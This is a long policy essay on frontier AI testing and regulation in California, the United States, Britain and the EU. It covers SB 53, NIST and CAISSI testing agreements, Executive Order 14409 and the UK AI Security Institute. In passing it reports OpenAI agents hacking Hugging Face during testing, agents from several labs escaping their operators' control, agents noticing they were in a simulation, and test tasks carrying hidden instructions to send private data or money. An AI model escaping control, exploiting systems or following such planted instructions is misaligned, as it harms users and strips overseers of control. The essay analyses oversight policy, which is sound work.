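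In August OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security controls. This is the best evidence so far that a company's own framework can change its behaviour even when that means delaying work. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 can do the same, since OpenAI had made its promises before the law existed and was under heavy public scrutiny after the hack.

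Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack in August. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports.

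It is easier to take a break-in at another company to court than a disagreement over three words in a framework. But to win a penalty under SB 53, the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework, misled the public about it, or missed a required filing or report. The Office of Emergency Services has already made it harder to argue that OpenAI missed a required filing or report for the hack itself.

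### The objection that the law sets no minimum

In February Johnston said SB 53's minimum requirements were very low. A company can adopt almost any safety plan, change it when it likes and still comply as long as it is honest about the plan. It could set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them, or choose weak safeguards for the models that reach them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

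The usual objection to a fixed minimum is that it would soon be outdated. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It also credits the law with holding companies to their safety commitments. A company could have dropped a voluntary commitment quietly, but SB 53 requires it to publish and explain the change.

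*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The study presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design the risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

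Singer and colleagues consider the law unfinished. A year after its passage, they want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state still has to decide how much detail a framework needs, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. Some contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in these decisions. One writer went to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, to OpenAI.

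The reply is convincing about test scores. If California had written a hacking benchmark into SB 53 in 2025, the benchmark would probably be too easy for the best models by now. But the legislature could set a minimum for clarity instead. It could require companies to state in their frameworks which test decides whether each safeguard applies, and forbid them to release a model while that condition is unclear. Companies would still choose the tests. Such a rule would have made OpenAI settle the meaning of its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

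### Audits in Illinois

A law can also set a minimum by requiring an independent audit. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions, requirements and means of enforcement as nearly identical. The main difference is that Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an independent third-party audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one.

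Before the February release, an auditor could usefully have asked OpenAI which reading of the framework it was using and whether the safeguards were in place. But the auditor would have had no better test for long-range autonomy than OpenAI had, and could not have judged whether the company's thresholds were strict enough without an outside standard to compare them with.

A compulsory audit might at least keep companies from deciding what auditors may examine. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, conduct a review. Mission Local reports that the company limited the review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. Their report was valuable, but the state couldn't use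 it to determine whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

### Whether the disclosures could lead to a standard

A standards committee would now have plenty of published material to work from. Large developers must cover the same ten topics in their frameworks and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Outside groups already compare companies' practices; the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, grades them using a set of indicators and an independent review panel. Other states may add to this material. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on laws built around published frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

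This material is most useful for showing where companies need common definitions. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that nobody could apply OpenAI's condition without an agreed measure of long-range autonomy. The argument over the hack showed a similar need to define how severe the flaws a model exploits must be for the model to count as critical. Outsiders could find these gaps only because OpenAI had published its framework. A committee could start by defining such terms, even if each company kept its own thresholds.

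The test results are less useful. SB 53 requires summaries but doesn't explicitly require companies to report how many attempts a model had, how many tokens it could use or whether anyone checked for cheating. As a result, a committee might be unable to compare two companies' scores for the same ability. Companies may also remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. California could ask for the missing details about testing now, without choosing a pass mark.

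Evidence about incidents is even scarcer. The public can't use California's records law to obtain incident reports or companies' summaries of the risks of internal use. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in January 2027. Since the Hugging Face hack didn't count as a reportable incident, those totals may not include it. Most of what the public knows about the hack comes from OpenAI's account and the reviewers it chose to admit.

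### California's move towards state standards

Newsom has now moved away from letting companies set the rules. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the governor ordered agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of SB 1047, including the ability to shut a model down. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI developers.

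Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and report more kinds of safety incidents. In an emergency, the state could order a model to be shut down immediately. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

California is already writing rules for the people who would test AI models, before it has settled what they should measure. Newsom's order told agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

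A committee analysis for the California Assembly describes a proposal for a state commission that would write a minimum standard for checking whether a system meets California law and an advanced standard that reflects emerging best practice. The minimum standard would be hard to write for frontier models as long as the law lets each company choose its own thresholds. The advanced standard could change as tests improve, but the commission would need enough expertise to judge when a practice is good enough to recommend.

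Companies are also trying to influence the new rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary and might also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. If the state bases its minimum requirements on what the largest developers already do, it will get a workable standard sooner, but other companies will have to copy methods that nobody has shown to be the best.

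Newsom's recommendations need legislation, and he leaves office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly. An auditing bill, AB 1, is planned for the 2027 session.

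## Voluntary testing by the United States government

The federal government began working on AI testing before California did, but its guidance and testing agreements are voluntary. No federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it. The voluntary approach dates from January 2023, when NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST has since issued much more guidance, much of it still in draft, and five large developers have agreed to let the government test their models.

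### The framework and the institute

In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary risk framework for AI and to update it periodically. The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation using it decides who is responsible for AI risks, works out how people will use a system and whom it might harm, measures the risks and acts on the results. The framework doesn't specify which tests to run or set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could follow it faithfully and make opposite decisions about the same product.

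The framework calls for organisations to test and validate their systems, but NIST did not publish a draft method for this until August 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) notes that requirements and evaluation methods vary a lot between fields, which helps explain why the draft has organisations build their own evaluations. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor for comment. This draft keeps the four functions but is named the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that super intelligence became the administration's official name for AI in September.

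For about 15 months, the government had a plan to connect NIST's work to a legal requirement. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Once NIST wrote guidance on red teaming, companies would have had to report the results of tests based on it.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of the technical work. Wiener cited the first draft of the institute's main guidance, on preventing the misuse of powerful models, in defence of SB 1047. In January 2025 the institute issued a second draft, which added advice for other companies in the AI supply chain, and NIST took comments until 15 March. But President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January, so the reporting duty that the guidance could have supported ended before the comment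 period did.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and help for industry in developing voluntary standards. The center is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Those governments may be slower to trust its measurements because it has a stake in how strict their rules are.

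### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, giving NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes as covering evaluations before release and other research.

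Developers may give the government versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This makes the tests more informative because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and someone may later find a jailbreak. Evaluators who have only the public version could measure the model's refusals rather than its capabilities.

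Companies can legally decline to sign an agreement, and NIST has no power to demand their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements didn't include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute did publish some results. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart reported on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

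*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a June instruction to the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

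The halt was almost total, but the center's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. NIST has also kept publishing methods, such as its November draft on measuring uplift. Outsiders can still read how the government recommends testing AI, but no longer what it finds when it tests the leading American models.

Supporters of a standards-first approach hope that laboratories will try different methods, compare results and learn which methods work. Laboratories can't compare results they never see, and this weakens the scientific case for voluntary testing. Chris Fall, who had just become CAISI's director when it signed the May agreements, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. He resigned after a few months.

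The center has had no permanent director since then, and the head of NIST is filling in. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement might bring the center more money and attention. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice if findings changed for political reasons.

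### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave security agencies the main role in testing models for hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of the work. NIST, the government's measurement specialist, has only a consulting role.

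The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners might include banks or power grid operators, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.

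A draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports objections from industry representatives that this would slow releases. Thirty days should be enough to run a hacking benchmark the government has already built. It probably isn't enough to recruit people for an uplift study, or to write new tasks if a model shows an unexpected ability.

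The order avoids one weakness of company testing because the government, rather than a developer that may want a low score, decides how capable the model is. But the developer still decides whether to submit the model, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It calls for "Binding Operational Directives" on cybersecurity only for the government's own civilian agencies.

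The benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model, although CAISSI could still test it under a separate agreement. A review just before release can come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, nearly two years after the company had agreed to government testing. The order allows developers to consult the government while they are still building a model, but doesn't require them to.

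### Compulsion without a public test

Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the government imposed mandatory export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the company said it would disable both models for all customers. The Congressional Research Service describes the decision as requiring Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

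The agencies still had until 1 August to finish the benchmark that would define such a model. So the government had the legal power to take a model off the market before it had a finished test for which models to worry about. Officials may have had good evidence about these two, but other developers could not look up a threshold to see whether the same might happen to them.

A developer can legally refuse to join the framework, but it knows that the government can restrict its product by other means. That may persuade companies to cooperate, but it could also make them wary of handing over a model with its safeguards removed if a high test score might lead to an export order. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic decision affects companies' compliance.

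### The undisclosed framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that it had asked AI companies to review the framework. An official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House had not released the document or the testing metrics, or announced when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

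CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. But in November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

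There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret, because published tasks could end up in training data or help attackers. Foreign governments might also learn from a published threshold which attacks American officials fear most.

These reasons are less convincing for the framework. The order calls for a classified benchmark but doesn't describe the voluntary framework as classified. Without revealing any test tasks, the government could presumably publish how a company submits a model, how many tokens the testers allow, whether they check for cheating and who receives the results. Other laboratories could then criticise the method, and companies that haven't joined would know what joining involves.

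| Part of the federal work | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Methods for benchmarks and uplift studies | Drafts, with a chance to comment |
| Test results for leading American models | Some reports from before the halt in 2026 |
| Hacking benchmark and its threshold | Nothing, because they are classified |
| Voluntary framework for developers | The outline in the executive order |

### Who checks the NSA's judgment

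*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the policy research group Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper argues that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch mistakes. The government will spend its limited time on models that pose little danger if the tasks are too easy, and a dangerous model may escape review if the testers use poor tools.

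This worry has a precedent in encryption. Outside cryptographers could explain the weakness in the NSA's random number generator because NIST had published the design. If a benchmark is classified, outside researchers can't examine its design for weaknesses.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluation methods, and it doesn't ask the government to publish the benchmark. The centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both would be manageable.

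This would be an improvement, because people who hadn't written the benchmark would try to find its faults. But the proposal would make the assessors more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them and already has contracts with them. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test was bad. Publishing a summary of each assessment, without the tasks, would help.

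The Federation also points out that the order has no criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful hacking model could help a company protect its network, but it could also give the company an advantage over its competitors. The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This seems easier to carry out than its other proposal, since eligibility rules wouldn't reveal how the government tests models.

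### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with the center. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not part of the testing agreements announced by May.

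*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The commitments are broader than the June order because they cover how companies run themselves as well as how well their models can hack. But Trump described what he wanted as "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

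The value of the audits depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor compares the company with. The day before Trump published the accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that safety claims about AI still rested entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies had chosen. It proposed an independent body to accredit evaluators and arrange their funding.

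Companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors work to detailed accounting rules and can lose their licences. AI auditors have no comparable rules for judging whether a company's tests are good enough. The accord could still help if the signatories published their audits, because a standards committee could compare them and see where auditors disagreed.

State law offers one way to enforce some of these federal promises. If a company copied a commitment from the accord into the safety framework it must publish in California, the state could seek a penalty for any breach. The company could avoid this risk by leaving the commitment out.

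### Bills in Congress and the attempt to override state laws

In 2024, committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, but neither bill became law. A statute could have fixed the institute's tasks and required it to publish its findings. Without one, each administration can change the institute's name, priorities and publication policy. NIST's risk framework has been more stable, perhaps because Congress directed NIST to write and update it.

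Other bills would require testing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, cited by the Congressional Research Service, would make developers evaluate certain AI models before deployment. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would set out frameworks for transparency and assessment and for security tests of frontier models. Such a bill could require companies to submit their models for testing and let an agency set and update the tasks and thresholds. Lawmakers who support the executive order and those who criticize it would then have to decide whether that agency should be NIST, the NSA or both.

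Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* explains that the June 2026 order builds on the December one. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court victory or an act of Congress to block one.

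There is a reasonable argument for a single national rule, since 50 states could demand 50 different tests, as happened on a smaller scale with boilers. But the boiler engineers had a code that could replace the states' own, and the federal government has no equivalent for frontier AI. If Congress overrode the state laws now, California could no longer require companies to publish their safety frameworks, and the federal replacement would be a voluntary framework that the public can't read.

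### Whether voluntary standards have led to law

Some of NIST's work has become legally important, mainly through state law. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. This is a modest form of standards-first regulation, because NIST published the guidance in 2024 and the legislature then gave companies a reason to follow it.

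Incident reporting may be next. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a NIST meeting of more than 400 people in May. NIST afterwards identified gaps in how organisations prepare for AI incidents and share information about them, and it plans to update its guidelines on responding to cyberattacks. If NIST writes strict enough reporting rules, California could designate them under SB 53, which would make them binding on any developer that chose to follow them.

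Federal purchasing could have a similar effect. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies could write tests for these qualities into their contracts. Companies want these contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) describes them pitching ideas to the government to keep contracts coming, while lawmakers criticised the government's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. However, a contract binds only the supplier that signs it, and a developer could apply the government's tests only to a special version of its model.

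For frontier models, the federal government has so far used voluntary testing more as a substitute for law than as preparation for it. Biden's order contained the clearest plan to connect testing to law, but that plan ended before NIST had finished the guidance. Trump's order rules out using its framework for mandatory approval, and his administration is trying to remove the state laws that could make voluntary standards matter.

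Four years is not a long time to develop a standard, and the Advanced Encryption Standard took almost five. But federal agencies already had a duty to use approved encryption, so it was clear they would have to follow the standard once NIST finished it. No similar duty would apply to a good AI test. Congress could create one without choosing the test, by requiring developers to give the government access to their models before release and requiring the government to publish its methods and a summary of its results. Companies could then no longer decline testing, and researchers would get the evidence they need to improve the tests.

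## The United Kingdom's research institute and its postponed law

Britain also relies on voluntary testing, but it has put far more money into the science than the United States has, and it still publishes much of what it learns. In 2024 a new Labour government promised to bind the developers of the most powerful models by law, but at the start of December 2026 it had no timetable for a bill.

### The AI Security Institute

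The government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its *Fourth progress report* put its technical team at more than 30 researchers in spring 2024. AISI now lists over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. It pays less than private companies but has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

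Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models before release. They benefit because AISI looks for weaknesses in the models' safeguards, which developers can fix before the public gets access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

The arrangement broke down for 17 days in autumn 2026. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

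*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House reversed its decision in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. In the meantime, AISI had no legal power to demand the models.

### What the institute has released

AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which it released in spring 2024. An evaluator supplies the tasks, the tools a model may use and a way of scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the model and records what it does. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect.

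If two laboratories describe their tests in Inspect's format, each can run the other's tasks and see which settings differed. Inspect doesn't determine what to test or what counts as a pass. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry's standard tool if the government keeps funding it. It would then be a modest technical standard, established through use instead of a committee vote.

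The institute also publishes findings, including its trends report and its studies of cheating and token limits, and ministers use them. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament on 7 September, cited AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. In June 2026 AISI released more of its research software and a five-language benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked.

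### Running the same test in several countries

AISI belongs to the international network of government institutes that published the July 2026 guidance on evaluation. The network has run joint tests since 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on a single model. Its third exercise tested AI agents, and the results were released at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe this exercise in detail in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

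In one half of the exercise, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the hacking ability of two models, which they called E and F. They used two public benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hard tasks, and Intercode, with 79 mostly easier ones. All three first ran the same baseline test, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then changed different settings, and the institutes divided the analysis among themselves.

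Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most, which makes it hard to measure "hacking ability" with a single score.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick its next word more randomly, worsened Model E's performance but hardly affected Model F's. Seah and colleagues suspect that two other settings explain the difference, because Model F's settings excluded the least likely words and Model E's didn't. A standard that fixed only the temperature could therefore leave laboratories with different results.

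Running out of tokens was also a misleading sign that a model needed a higher limit. Model E ran out on about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, compared with 19 per cent for Model F, which usually ended its attempts before reaching the limit. Yet doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely helped Model E. Both models stopped improving before 1 million tokens. Less than a year later, newer models could use 50 million.

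Chance also had a large effect on the results. Model F solved each of 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, so its score would depend heavily on whether one success was enough to count a task as solved.

Singapore led the other half of the exercise, which tested whether two more models behaved safely in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless in themselves but contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. Singapore ran the tests, and institutes with fluent speakers marked the records. The better model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the other passed about 23 per cent.

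Two further AI models marked the same records. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of the tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In some cases an agent had started on a criminal request and then stopped to ask a question. The human markers failed it for partly complying, but some AI markers passed it because it hadn't finished the crime.

The human markers didn't always agree with each other either. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some markers gave every record a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to say that a record was impossible to judge.

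Translation caused a different kind of error. A translator might change a name in the task but not in the software tool the agent needed, and the tool would then fail. The failure could be mistaken for a difference in how the model behaves in Hindi or Telugu. Each language had only 156 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, so a gap of 2 percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation.

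Seah and colleagues were studying methods and didn't intend the scores to judge the models. Their most useful finding for a regulator may be how much the institutes still had to agree on after choosing the tasks.

### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, repeated the aim but didn't name a bill. The advocacy group ControlAI reports in a briefing that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would make companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, and that the government promised to turn AISI into a statutory body.

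By mid-2025 ministers had put off the short bill they first planned in favour of a broader one later. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 only that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. That summer, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself escaped their operators' control. In September Narayan announced £115 million for work on biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents, but no AI bill.

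A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called for one. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mostly about harms that already happen, such as sexualised deepfakes and prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities. The committee complained that developers can pass legal liability to the often weaker organisations that use their systems. It wanted a law covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator to enforce it, which is much more than Labour had promised in 2024.

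The government replied on 20 November that existing specialist regulators would continue to have a role. Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Ministers have another bill in progress, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and it also covers data centres and managed IT providers. But it mainly regulates organisations that hackers might attack, and Burnham acknowledged that it doesn't fully address the wider problems of AI.

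### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

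There is a reasonable case for this order. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so Britain alone has limited power over them. Companies would also find one set of rules easier to follow than twenty.

But the plan depends on agreement between governments that want very different things. Butcher notes that President Trump thinks American developers should largely police themselves. Even the institutes in the joint exercise, which were willing partners, struggled to agree on what counted as a pass. The first guardrail also comes close to requiring alignment, which still has no accepted test.

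The guardrails on reporting and outside checks require much less scientific work, and Britain could enact versions of them now. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the 2027 summit, so there seems little reason for a domestic law on incident reporting to wait for it.

### Whether the institute helped or delayed the law

AISI has produced knowledge that a law would need. Someone drafting a testing duty today could draw on its work on record-keeping, cheating and token limits. Very little of this existed in 2023. A future regulator could also get advice from people who have tested frontier models for years, which would be much quicker than hiring its own experts.

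The suspicion that AISI made delay easier is based mostly on how ministers have talked about the institute. When Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation might come eventually, he pointed out that AISI already had early access to recent models. In his September statement, he presented the institute's work as part of what the government was already doing. Without AISI, he would have had less to tell MPs who asked why there was no law.

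That doesn't show that Labour would have legislated sooner if the institute hadn't existed. The United States has a much smaller institute and no federal testing law either. The British delay has other explanations, including disagreement inside the government. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks to cover.

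Burnham's stated reason for waiting was the need for international principles. Better tests would not remove that need, so unfinished science doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. AISI most needs a law giving it access to models before release, and such a law wouldn't depend on a finished test. The loss of access in September gave ministers a strong argument for one, but they chose to lobby Washington instead.

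### What the institute can't do without legal powers

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's work but identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules. It warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. If AISI found a serious danger the day before a release, it could warn the company and ministers but couldn't stop the release.

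The committee also wants controls on models that companies are still training or using internally. Tests just before release come too late for these models, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. And the committee wants the government to define which risks are acceptable.

A legal right of access might have helped in September. Companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, but they could have answered the White House request by saying that British law required them to share the models. A formal American ban would have been harder to get around. The right would also be difficult to enforce against a developer with little business in Britain.

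People who want a law disagree about whether AISI should hold the new powers. ControlAI would make it the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The paper proposes a narrow bill on frontier AI that leaves thresholds, evaluation metrics and rules on model access to authorities that can update them.

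Keeping the two roles apart seems wise, because companies and foreign institutes share information with AISI more freely when it can't fine anyone. But this would solve only part of the problem. If a separate regulator relied on AISI's results, developers would soon be as cautious with AISI's testers as with the regulator.

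## The EU's high-risk rules and their late standards

The European Union passed its law first and left standards bodies to work out the technical details. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties for high-risk AI systems. Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards at the Commission's request, were supposed to publish standards well before then explaining in detail how to meet them. By that date they had published one standard, and EU legislators had just postponed the duties.

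### From a legal duty to a standard

Since 1985, legislators have written the "essential requirements" of European product law, and standards bodies have worked out the technical details. Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, public benefits and border control. Annex I lists existing product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under one of those laws.

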